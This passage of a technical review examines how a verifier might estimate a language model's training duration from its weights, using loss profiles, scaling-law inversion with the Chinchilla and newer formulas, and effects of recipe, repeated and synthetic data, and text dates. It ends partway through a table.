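Only about 60% of tokens met any of Xia and colleagues' criteria, mostly because the perplexity of the others fluctuated too much. The leftover tokens followed different trends in different models, but each model had its own set of them, so this may reflect the choice of tokens more than the size of the model. The overlap also had an exception, since one group of tokens kept rising in perplexity in the 1.3-billion-parameter model but rose and then fell in larger models at the same overall perplexity. Because all the OPT models shared their data and most of their recipe, the study can't show whether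 two different recipes give the same profile at equal perplexity. Xia and colleagues expect the relationship to be less clear when models differ in training corpus or architecture.

### Predicting one loss from another

The simplest profile consists of a model's losses on two kinds of text. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured such pairs for 528 models, 88 trained on each of six datasets. One dataset was entirely code and others had little or none. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and their training budgets varied widely. The team recorded only the final losses of complete runs.

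For models trained on the same data, the two losses followed a curve that researchers call a shifted power law:

L₂ ≈ K × (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

L₁ is the loss on text like the training data, and L₂ is the loss on the other text. E₁ and E₂ are the levels the two losses would approach with unlimited model size and data, and K and κ are constants fitted to the measurements. Size and training duration don't appear in the formula, so they change only where a model lies on the curve.

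The following table uses invented models and an invented curve, with K = 1, κ = 1.3, E₁ = 1.8 and E₂ = 1.6. The first three models were trained on the same web text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on web text | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, long run | 400 million | 100 billion | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Large, short run | 1.5 billion | 20 billion | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Small, better optimiser | 400 million | 60 billion | 2.30 | 2.01 |
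| Small, with code in its data | 400 million | 130 billion | 2.30 | 1.40 |

The loss on code doesn't help the verifier tell the first three models apart, because the curve already predicts it from the loss on web text. Counting parameters identifies the large model. The two small models trained only on web text remain indistinguishable, although one processed 40% fewer tokens. The fourth model's loss on code is lower than any amount of training on the web text could make it, so the verifier would conclude that its developer used other data.

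The shape of the curve also affects how useful a text is for estimating how long a model was trained. When the models had learned from text with little or no code, κ for their loss on code was sometimes well above 1, so each further improvement on ordinary text brought a smaller improvement on code. For multiple-choice questions, κ was often below 1, so each further improvement on ordinary text brought a larger improvement on the questions. With K = 1 and κ = 0.5, lowering L₁ − E₁ from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the loss on the questions by 0.08, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.13. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions may resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn only when they are larger or further into training. Texts like these would be the most sensitive to additional training late in a run, when the loss on ordinary text barely changes.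 Their loss would still not show whether a model had a longer run or a better optimiser.

The models behind the original curve all had the same architecture and basic recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test whether models still fell on that curve when the training data, tokenizer, architecture, size, context length or optimiser settings changed. They measured loss per byte of text so that they could compare models with different tokenizers.

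Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from the same corpus moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture had minor effects, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings had little or none. The architectures included Llama, a transformer that uses all the earlier tokens in its context, and Mamba, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state and updates it with each token.

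In these results, a different data mixture changes the relation between a model's losses on different texts, so its loss profile can reveal the difference. A more efficient optimiser or architecture lets a model reach the same point on the loss curve with fewer tokens, which gives the same profile as a longer run. The verifier therefore needs to learn about the optimiser and architecture from the developer or from test runs.

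The agreement may be less exact than a verifier would need. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared plotted points, without fitting curves, for model size, context length and optimiser settings, so they did not measure the remaining scatter precisely. The curves they did fit were less accurate at high losses, which mostly come from early checkpoints. They also took measurements over whole corpora and sets of questions, whereas a verifier could pick groups of tokens on which size or training duration leaves a larger difference.

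### The same phases in three architectures

A model's predictions can also be compared with simple statistics of its training text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) does this for 1,418 model checkpoints. They come from the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, two sizes of an open reproduction of GPT-2, and 18 small models trained for the paper. Those 18 are six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, a modern form of recurrent network. The three architectures were trained on the same text in the same order, about 2 billion tokens.

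The team recorded the probability that each model gave to one word in each of about 78,000 web sentences that appear in neither training corpus. They compared it with the word's n-gram probability, which is how often the word comes next when the previous n − 1 words appear in the training text. For "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris", the 1-gram probability only measures how common the word is. The 2-gram probability measures how often it follows "is", and the 5-gram probability measures how often it follows "capital of France is".

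In every model, the correlation with 1-gram probabilities peaked first, then the correlation with 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to 5-gram. Chang and colleagues had seen this order in a single small transformer design. Michaelov and colleagues found it in all three architectures, on two training corpora, and across models whose parameter counts varied by a factor of more than 800.

They then fitted a regression that predicted each model's log-probabilities from three measures: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. The fit peaked early in training, when the model's predictions follow word frequency most closely, and the three measures then explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit fell sharply after that before levelling off. After the first few dozen steps (128 steps in the smallest model), the measures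 always explained at least half of the variance.

The weights of the three measures change quickly early in training and then begin to settle, as the correlation between a word's loss and its rarity did in the previous section. This is a disadvantage for estimating how long a model was trained. However, a verifier doesn't need the developer's own corpus to compute the weights, since the patterns hardly changed when the team took its word counts from the corpus that the model had not trained on.

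Predictions also agreed closely across architectures. From step 80 (about 42 million tokens) onward, the log-probabilities of any two of the 18 new models at the same step correlated at 0.93 or more. This suggests that a verifier could use reference checkpoints from one architecture to examine a model of another. But these models had only 130 to 169 million parameters, and their runs were less than a hundredth as long as a Pythia run.

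The timing of the phases differed far more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. The number of tokens processed did not explain the timing better than the number of steps. Models trained on the smaller corpus, OpenWebText, processed about half a million tokens per step, a quarter as many as the Pythia models, but generally entered the phases after fewer steps, and therefore after less than a quarter as many tokens.

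A verifier who estimated the training duration of one of these models by comparing it with Pythia checkpoints would therefore overestimate it more than fourfold, at least this early in training. Michaelov and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The two sets of runs differed in both data and batch size, the number of tokens processed before each weight update. If the number of updates matters most early in training, a model trained with very large batches would look as if it had a shorter run than it did.

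### Differences that remain between sizes

Michaelov and colleagues found that the correlation between a model's predictions and 1-gram and other low-order probabilities fell more during training in larger models than in smaller ones, which kept predicting partly by frequency. The smaller models matched the 5-gram probabilities nearly as well as the larger ones. The team suggests that small models may lack the capacity to replace simple rules with more complex ones.

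This comparison doesn't show whether size affects a profile apart from its effect on overall loss. It matched models by training step, and a larger model usually has a lower loss after the same number of steps. The difference could disappear if the models were matched by perplexity instead, as it did for most token groups in the OPT study.

Xia and colleagues tried to construct texts that small language models would predict better than large ones. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in film subtitles with random ones, and they also tested the models on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Larger models still had lower perplexity on all of these texts. One likely reason is that larger models are better at picking up whatever pattern the preceding text contains, even when that text is noise.

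They then had the models generate the texts. At each position, they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probability for each token from the 125-million-parameter model's, discarded tokens with a negative result and chose the next token from the rest. For example, a token with probabilities of 0.30 in the small model and 0.10 in the large one scores 0.20, while a token with 0.05 and 0.40 is discarded. The resulting texts were grammatical but made little sense. In one, a narrator goes to bed, wakes her husband and then finds herself still asleep.

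Perplexity on these texts rose steadily with model size across all six OPT models, although only two of them had helped generate the texts. It also rose with size in the GPT-Neo models, which a different group had trained on a different corpus. During training, the smallest OPT model kept improving on the texts, the 1.3-billion-parameter model improved and then got worse, and the larger models got worse for most of training. Models of different sizes with the same overall perplexity had different perplexities on these texts.

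Models with equal perplexity therefore differ in some of their predictions, and suitable texts can reveal the difference. A verifier needs texts that distinguish a model with a long training run from one with an efficient recipe when both have the same size and average loss. The same procedure could generate candidates by subtracting one such model's probabilities from the other's, though nobody appears to have tried this. The candidates would be useful only if they also distinguished other models with long runs from other models with efficient recipes, as the small-model texts distinguished GPT-Neo models of different sizes.

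### How the data mixture changes order and timing

If a token's place in the order of learning depended heavily on the data mixture, a verifier would need reference runs with exactly the developer's mixture. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* tested this dependence with its arithmetic problems of lengths one to ten. One model trained on equal numbers of problems of each length, and the other on a mixture where each length's share was roughly proportional to the inverse square of the length, so the shortest problems made up about 65% of the data and the longest less than 1%.

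After training each model for 400,000 steps, the team compared when the two models had learned the same 10,000 test problems. They kept the 5,955 problems that both models learned while the team was taking measurements, and ranked them for each model by when it learned them. The ranks in the two runs correlated at 0.87, which means that a problem's rank in one run typically differs from the rank predicted from the other run by about 850 positions, or 14% of the list. The differences were larger for problems that the models learned late.

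For comparison, ages of acquisition correlated at 0.84 across Chang and colleagues' five runs, which shared a data mixture. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the two figures suggest that changing the mixture affects the broad order of acquisition little more than changing the random seed does.

The 0.87 may still be too high, because the team left out problems that only one of the two models learned, and these are the clearest disagreements about order. Problem length probably also accounts for much of the agreement, since longer problems need more steps of calculation whatever the mixture. Ordinary text has no such built-in scale of difficulty. The Xiaohongshu team repeated its analysis of the training curve on real text, using a 19-million-parameter model with three data mixtures and two tokenizers. The learning times and a shared pulse reproduced the rate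 at which the average loss fell, with an R² between 0.955 and 0.988 (1 would be a perfect match). These runs show that the description works for several mixtures, but they don't test whether the model learned the same tokens first in each.

Changing the mixture changed the learning times. The experiment that gave extra weight to documents the model was about to learn from ranked documents into ten bands, then sampled more from the top bands and less from the bottom ones. This made validation loss fall 11% faster. A second version adapted the sampling during training, on a new 290-million-parameter model trained for 5 billion tokens. After the first 1,000 steps, it repeatedly predicted how much further the loss on each document would fall and sampled more of the documents with the largest predicted drops. The model reached a given validation loss about 1.12 times sooner than an otherwise identical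 model trained on the unchanged mixture.

A speed-up of this size would cause a small error. If a model learned everything sooner by the same factor, 200 billion tokens of training would look like 224 billion. That 12% error is well within the 30% accuracy that the European Commission asks of providers. However, both models were small and trained briefly, and the speed-ups on the arithmetic problems were several times larger.

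Some training may not affect the profile. On the arithmetic task, the team resumed training from a checkpoint, with wrong answers on some of the problems that the reference model had not learned by the end of its run. These problems made up 5% of the new training data. Over the next 10,000 steps, the validation loss was almost the same as with correct answers. The model had apparently learned nothing from these problems in either case, although they took as much computation to process as any others. A run that includes many tokens of text too difficult for the model will therefore look shorter than it was. When the team instead put the wrong answers on problems that the model had learned early, the model forgot some of what it knew and its loss rose. The loss then fell at about the same rate as before, but from a higher starting point.

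### Estimating duration when the pace is unknown

The broad order in which models learn things carries over between recipes much better than the number of tokens they need to learn each thing. Suppose a new recipe keeps the order but makes a model learn everything c times as fast as the reference run. After D tokens, the model has the same profile as a reference checkpoint at c × D tokens. The verifier can measure c × D from the profile, but not c or D separately.

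In the previous section's example, a profile matched a reference checkpoint at 216 billion tokens. The true figure is 193 billion if the developer's recipe was 1.12 times as fast as the reference, 54 billion if it was four times as fast, and 432 billion if it was half as fast. Measuring the loss on more text would make the 216 billion estimate more precise but would not narrow this range.

Real recipes don't speed up or slow down the learning of all tokens by the same factor. In the Xiaohongshu team's experiment, reweighting the data sped up the learning of targeted tokens more than that of others. A model trained this way would match no reference checkpoint exactly, which is the warning sign described in the previous section. This sign would be least reliable for late-learned tokens, because the order in which they are learned varies most between runs, and these are the tokens that distinguish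 one long run from another.

A verifier who suspects that a developer has under-reported its training tokens needs only a minimum for the true number. If the reference checkpoints come from the fastest recipe that anyone could plausibly have used, no other developer's model should learn more per token. A model whose loss profile matches the reference checkpoint at 216 billion tokens was then trained on at least that many, within measurement error, and a much lower declaration would be suspicious. The argument fails if the developer has a better recipe than the verifier knows about. It also gives a weak minimum for developers with ordinary recipes, who could have trained on far more tokens than the profile suggests.

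## A calculation: from measured loss to a number of training tokens

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training duration. A verifier who has the weights can count the parameters, measure the loss, and solve the formula for the duration. The figures below are an original calculation with published coefficients.

### The loss formula

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and researchers call it the Chinchilla law after the model that the DeepMind team built to test its findings. The team fitted this formula to the final losses of its training runs:

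L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P is the number of parameters and D is the training duration in tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training, because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A / P^α, is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the token term, B / D^β, is the extra loss from limited training. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats.

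Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares the formula's prediction for Chinchilla with its prediction for a hypothetical model with 13 billion parameters trained on 8.5 trillion tokens.

| Model | E | Size term | Token term | Predicted loss | Compute (6 × P × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
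| 13 billion parameters, 8.5 trillion tokens | 1.690 | 0.148 | 0.098 | 1.936 | 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

The two losses are practically equal, although one model processed six times as many training tokens as the other. The parameter count distinguishes the models, but splitting the loss by token group might not, since models of different sizes with equal perplexity make similar predictions on most tokens.

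### Solving for the tokens

With P known, the formula rearranges to

D = (B / (L − E − A / P^α))^(1/β)

*Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same inversion for models trained on molecules written as strings of characters. The paper uses it to plot which combinations of model size and training tokens reach a given loss, not to estimate an unknown training duration.

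Suppose a verifier measures a loss of 1.937 on a model with 70 billion parameters. Subtracting E and the size term leaves 0.164 nats for the token term, which corresponds to 1.4 trillion tokens. The example loss comes from the same formula and coefficients, so recovering a token count from it does not test the method. A real verifier would have to rely on coefficients estimated from other runs, and the estimates for this law have changed a good deal since 2022.

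Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They traced the difference from DeepMind's coefficients to two mistakes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the token term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped too early, as the DeepMind team later confirmed. The early stop also made the reported uncertainty far too small; Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used a more exact method to read the same chart and also found an uncertainty interval more than forty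 times as wide as the published one.

DeepMind's practical advice, to increase model size and training tokens in equal proportion, survived the correction. The inversion is much less robust:

| Coefficients | E | Size term | Left for the token term | Tokens inferred from a loss of 1.937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022, rounded | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.164 | 1.4 trillion |
| The same before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.158 | 0.96 trillion |
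| Refitted in 2024 | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.038 | 8.8 trillion |

The three answers come from versions of one formula fitted to largely the same runs, yet the highest is nine times the lowest. The main reason is E, which accounts for about nine tenths of the loss, so a small error in E causes a large error in the loss left after subtracting it. Besiroglu and colleagues give their E a standard error of 0.03. Changing E alone by that much in either direction would put the last answer in the table anywhere from about 2 trillion to nearly 600 trillion tokens. That exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because errors in the other coefficients partly offset errors in E. The model is also well outside the range of the data, since DeepMind's runs stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

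### Newer formulas

Several teams have found that the drop in loss from doubling the training tokens depends on model size, whereas the Chinchilla law makes it the same for all model sizes. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the difference in loss between models trained on less and more text grew with model size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the Chinchilla law fitted well at intermediate sizes and durations but poorly at the extremes, and extrapolated badly to a model of 1.7 billion parameters.

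Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and proposed a law with nine coefficients, called Farseer, in which the effect of more tokens depends on model size. When they predicted larger runs than those they had fitted, the average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla law. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, got much worse results from Farseer, with errors above 4% when they extrapolated to more tokens, and suggest that its many coefficients are hard to fit. Their own law adds a single exponent k to the Chinchilla law:

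L = E + (A / P^α + B / D^β)^k

This is the Chinchilla law when k = 1. If k is below 1, extra tokens help a large model more than a small one. On the team's two large sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. It was between 0.77 and 0.90 on DeepMind's original measurements and on a set of code models, and in both cases the new law was no more accurate than the Chinchilla law.

The Meta team's law extrapolated better on most tests. Fitted to the smaller runs in the team's set of 134, it predicted three much larger runs with an average error of 0.70%, against 5.17% for the Chinchilla law. On Li and colleagues' runs, the two laws had similar errors at the largest scales, 2.31% and 2.46%. At a loss of 1.94 nats, a 0.70% error is 0.014 nats and a 2.31% error is 0.045 nats.

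### What doubling the tokens does to the loss

With the coefficients published in 2022, doubling the training of the 70-billion-parameter model from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion tokens lowers its predicted loss by 0.029 nats, or 1.5%. With the refitted coefficients, the drop is 0.017 nats. The Meta team's law, with coefficients from the team's own runs, gives a larger drop of about 0.05 nats, which would be easier for a verifier to detect. The same doubling lowers the predicted loss of a 13-billion-parameter model by about 0.04 nats. The Chinchilla law fitted to the same runs gives 0.024 nats at both sizes. All these figures extrapolate far beyond the runs used to fit the laws. The Meta team's models had fewer than 5 billion parameters.

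A simple rule converts an error in the loss into an error in the tokens. Differentiating the Chinchilla law gives

relative error in D ≈ error in L / (β × token term)

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the denominator is 0.28 × 0.163, or 0.046 nats. An error of 0.01 nats therefore moves the estimate by roughly a fifth, from 1.4 trillion tokens to either 1.1 or 1.8 trillion. To match the 30% accuracy that the European Commission asks of providers, a verifier would have to know the expected loss at 1.4 trillion tokens to within about 0.012 nats, or 0.007 nats with the refitted coefficients.

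The denominator shrinks during training because the token term shrinks. After 14 trillion tokens, the denominator would be about half as large, so the same error in the loss would cause about twice the relative error in the estimated number of tokens.

### Sampling error

A test text is only a sample, so the measured loss differs a little from the loss the model would have on unlimited text of the same kind. If we assume that single-token losses are independent and have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the standard error of the mean loss over a million tokens is 2.5 / √1,000,000, or 0.0025 nats. By the rule above, that corresponds to a 5% error in the estimated number of training tokens.

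Losses on tokens in the same document are not independent, since a model that has seen little text on a document's subject will do badly throughout. If a million tokens carry only as much information as 100,000 independent ones, the error rises to 0.008 nats in the loss and 17% in the estimated number of training tokens. Scoring more text takes little compute and reduces the error. Li and colleagues used a validation set of 30 million tokens, which would bring the error in the token estimate down to about 3%. Scoring the unknown model and the reference models on the same text reduces it further, because most of the random variation from the choice of text affects all the models alike.

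Splitting the text into groups makes the problem harder. If a verifier divides a million tokens into 40 equal groups, each group has 25,000 tokens, and the standard error of its mean loss is 0.016 nats even if the tokens are independent. At the slope above, an error of that size changes the estimated number of training tokens by about 35%.

Two runs with the same recipe and duration also end with slightly different losses. Li and colleagues' measurements scattered around their fitted curves by 0.0004 to 0.002 bits per character, with the least scatter for the largest models. At four characters per token, that is 0.001 to 0.006 nats per token, which includes error in the fit as well as differences between runs. A verifier who knew the recipe and had enough text could therefore measure the loss accurately enough to tell a training run of 1.4 trillion tokens from one of 2.8 trillion.

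### Differences in recipe

Training recipes change the loss by more than that. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) compares its models with the Pythia family on the test portion of the Pile, the corpus on which both were trained. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, had a loss of 1.582 nats after training on 299.9 billion tokens. The Cerebras-GPT model with 13 billion parameters had a lower loss, 1.572 nats, after 257.1 billion tokens, which is 14% fewer.

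By the 2022 coefficients, the slightly larger size accounts for 0.004 nats of the difference, while the shorter run should have raised the loss by 0.011. The newer recipe therefore lowered the loss by about 0.017 nats. A verifier who knew only the Pythia family and corrected for size would estimate about 325 billion tokens for the other model, which is 27% too high. The two recipes use the same corpus and similar designs, about as close a match as a verifier could expect, yet the error is nearly as large as the Commission allows.

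Dey and colleagues also tested a different way of setting starting weights and learning rates as models grow, and it lowered the loss by 0.4%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a loss reduction of that size would look like the effect of 19% more training tokens.

Poor settings have the opposite effect. They would make a model look as if it had trained for less time than it did. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla law doesn't predict the loss of a run with badly chosen settings. Videau and colleagues used near-optimal learning rates and batch sizes at every model size and duration, so their law describes well-tuned runs.

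Filtering the training text is another common improvement. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) notes that removing noisy text lets models reach a lower loss with the same compute. But the effect of a filter on measured loss also depends on the text a verifier uses for the measurement. Dey and colleagues scored Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. The 12-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.601 on the ordinary Pile, 0.019 higher than its counterpart trained on the same number of tokens with duplicates. A verifier using that counterpart as the reference would estimate that the model had trained on about 230 billion tokens, when the true number was 300 billion. Yet the models trained without duplicates were usually better at question-answering and similar tasks. Dey and colleagues suggest that the models trained with duplicates may have seen copies of some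 test documents during training.

The effect of the recipe is so large partly because a verifier can't average it away with more test text. More text shrinks the sampling error, but the difference in loss between two recipes is as large on a billion tokens as on a million. A verifier can shrink that difference by refitting the law for each recipe. When Li and colleagues did this for a mixture of English and Chinese text, their law predicted the loss of held-out models with 3.2 billion parameters to within 0.08%. At a loss of 1.94, that is 0.0015 nats, or about 3% in the number of training tokens.

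### Repeated, synthetic and distilled text

The token term assumes that every training token is new to the model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that developers often break this assumption because good text is scarce. DeepMind also repeated text when it trained Chinchilla. The model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the largest web collection in its training data 1.24 times, but through only 13% of the code collection.

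A model learns less from a second reading of a text than from the first, and still less from later readings. Scaling laws for repeated text therefore replace D with an effective number of tokens, the number of new tokens that would have lowered the loss by the same amount. A verifier who inverts the formula estimates this effective number, but the compute threshold depends on all the tokens processed. In the Commission's example, a model trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens processes about 10 trillion tokens. If the repeats together taught the model as much as 0.61 trillion new tokens (an invented figure), the effective number would be 0.67 trillion, and the verifier would underestimate the compute fifteenfold. A developer could therefore conceal a long run by repeating a small corpus many times and declaring only the number of distinct tokens, though the model would be somewhat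 worse.

Synthetic text, written by another model, can cause an error in the opposite direction. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. They then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same validation loss 5 to 10 times sooner than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook chapters that the model wrote from keywords gave a clearly higher loss.

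By the 2022 coefficients, a fivefold speed-up lowers the 70-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.059 nats and a tenfold one by 0.078, two to three times the effect of doubling the tokens. Speed-ups of 5 to 10 times may not hold for a model that large. The longest runs used 200 billion tokens, and the team extrapolated curves fitted to shorter runs to as many as 8 trillion. The ordinary text was also unfiltered, which left a lot of room for improvement, and larger models gained less from synthetic text than longer runs did. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data, and 2.7 times faster than on an existing synthetic collection, but these are the developers' claims about their own method.

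Videau and colleagues describe a law by Busbridge and colleagues that predicts a distilled model's loss from its parent's loss, its own size and the number of distillation tokens. Someone who has only the distilled model knows its size and can measure its loss, but can't solve for the number of tokens without the parent's loss. Judged by its loss, a distilled model that learned quickly from a good parent would look like an ordinary model trained on more tokens.

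### One duration from every group

An average loss gives only one estimate of training duration and no way to tell whether it is sound. With the loss profile, the verifier can estimate the duration separately from each group of tokens and check whether the estimates agree.

The verifier trains or collects reference models of known training duration, similar in size to the unknown model. For each token group, they plot the reference models' losses against duration and fit a curve. They then measure the unknown model's loss on each group, find the duration at which that group's curve has the same loss, and note the margin of error. If a developer used the reference recipe but trained for less time, every group should give the same short duration, within its margin.

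This example uses three invented groups of text, whose reference curves have the form F + S / D^β, where D is the number of training tokens in trillions. F is the group's floor, and S is the loss above the floor after 1 trillion tokens. For web prose, F is 2.00, S is 0.18 and β is 0.28. For factual text, F is 1.60, S is 0.40 and β is 0.30. For code, F is 0.90, S is 0.30 and β is 0.40. The developer of each model below has declared 1 trillion training tokens.

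| Model | Loss on prose | Loss on facts | Loss on code | Durations read off (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference recipe, 1 trillion tokens | 2.181 | 1.997 | 1.202 | 0.98, 1.03, 0.98 |
| Reference recipe, 4 trillion tokens | 2.122 | 1.864 | 1.072 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 |
| Recipe four times as fast, 1 trillion tokens | 2.122 | 1.864 | 1.072 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 |
| Extra code in the data, 1 trillion tokens | 2.184 | 2.010 | 1.110 | 0.92, 0.92, 2.4 |

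The first model passes the check, and its losses support the declaration. The second also passes, and its losses show that the declaration is false. The fourth fails because its loss on code suggests 2.4 trillion tokens, while its other losses suggest 0.92 trillion. Its developer declared the duration truthfully, and the failed check correctly indicates that the verifier should not give a figure based on these reference models. Later training that raises the loss on some groups of text more than others could produce a similar disagreement.

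The third model is the dangerous case because its developer is honest but appears to have understated the number of training tokens fourfold. Every group gives an estimate of 4 trillion tokens, so the model passes the check. Based on the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the check should detect an unusual data mixture but miss a better optimiser, and usually a better architecture. It may detect some architectural differences, since some models from another developer fell noticeably off the curves that relate losses on different texts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this happened because these models used one table of numbers both to read tokens and to predict them.

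Estimates of training duration from encyclopaedic text and from code might also differ if the model was trained on Wikipedia many times but on only part of its code dataset, even though its developer did nothing unusual.

How much the groups can disagree before a model fails the check depends on their margins of error, which differ. An error of 0.01 nats moves the first model's estimate by about 20% for prose but 8% for facts or code. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the same error moves the prose estimate by about 30%. A verifier could set the limits by measuring the disagreement in models that were honestly reported and left out of the reference curves, with different random seeds and ordinary variations in recipe.

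### The reference models a verifier would need

The reference models should be finished runs, because a mid-run checkpoint has not gone through the final phase of training at a low learning rate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* warns that such a checkpoint has a higher loss than a model whose developer planned to stop there. In its experiments, performance was clearly worse when the learning-rate schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. A verifier who compared a finished model with mid-run checkpoints would therefore overestimate how long the finished model was trained.

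The reference models should also be the same size as the unknown model, so that the size term is constant and the verifier doesn't have to estimate it. Kang and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to models with 1 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens, and predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens to within 0.41%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, an error of 0.41% in the loss would be 0.008 nats, which would change the estimated number of training tokens by about 17%. The difficulty is that four reference runs of that model, at 0.7, 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 trillion tokens, would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than seven times the compute of the run under investigation, and would cover only one recipe.

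Videau and colleagues showed that their law can be fitted using only small models trained for many different durations and larger models trained briefly. For Li and colleagues' data, such a set of runs took 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute of the 70-billion-parameter run. The fitted law had an average error of 1.5% on much larger runs, and 1.15% on the Meta team's own data. At a loss of 1.94 nats, these errors are 0.029 and 0.022 nats, about the same as the drop in loss that the 2022 coefficients give for doubling the training tokens.

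The small runs must also differ in their ratio of tokens to parameters. Developers often keep this ratio fixed as they scale up, which makes the token term a power of the parameter count. If α and β are also nearly equal, as they are in the refitted Chinchilla law, a fit cannot separate the two terms' contributions to the loss, which the inversion requires. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that, at a fixed ratio, the uncertainty in A grows without limit as the two exponents approach each other. A developer's own series of models would therefore make a poor reference set if all of them were trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

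The verifier would need to repeat the calculation for several recipes, including the best one known when the developer trained the model. If the developer hands over its data and settings, the verifier can train small models with that recipe and measure how quickly they learn. That would remove most of the error from not knowing the recipe, but the verifier would have to trust the developer to disclose the true one, and it turned to the weights because it doubted the developer's word.

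## Released models tested on text of different dates

A language model usually predicts text best when the text comes from the same period as its training data. A verifier can check a developer's stated training cutoff date by grouping test documents by month or year and comparing the model's loss across the groups. Dates also matter for estimating training duration, because text from a different period raises the loss, as a shorter training run would.

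### Testing a model on another year's text

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how much the wrong period costs. They took three large collections of web text, all starting in 2013, and trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection. DeepMind's rule for matching tokens to model size set the length of every run. They then tested each model on the text of every year. Some years' text is easier to predict than others', so they reported the excess loss:

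ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on 2014 text has a loss of 2.60 nats on 2020 text, and a model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 2.52 nats on the same text. The excess loss of the 2014 model on 2020 text is then 0.08 nats.

Excess loss was smallest when the training and test text came from neighbouring years, and it grew smoothly with the gap between them. It grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. The models had the same size and training budget, so a verifier who judged them by their loss on 2020 text would wrongly conclude that the 2014 model had a shorter run. Using a larger model doesn't avoid the problem, according to earlier work that *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) summarises.

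The subtraction is necessary because the web changes. Thomas and colleagues found that web documents became longer and easier to compress over the years, and that Common Crawl, which publishes regular copies of much of the web, widened its coverage in 2017. A plain curve of loss against year reflects both these changes and the effect of the training data. Someone examining a single released model has no yearly models to subtract and needs another way to control for changes in the text.

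### Versions of the same article

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested models on monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. Each article's subject stays the same from month to month, so most of the change in loss comes from the edits.

For each model, the team measured the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every version. They averaged the results for each month after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%, because an article might consist of nothing but a redirect for a month. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

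relative perplexity = (this month's perplexity − lowest month's) / (highest month's − lowest month's)

The month that scores 0 is the effective cutoff, the date of the version the model predicts best. The low point is often shallow, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating the effective cutoff as a spread of dates.

The following perplexities are invented, for two models with the same training data.

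| Version of the articles | Short run: perplexity | Relative | Long run: perplexity | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
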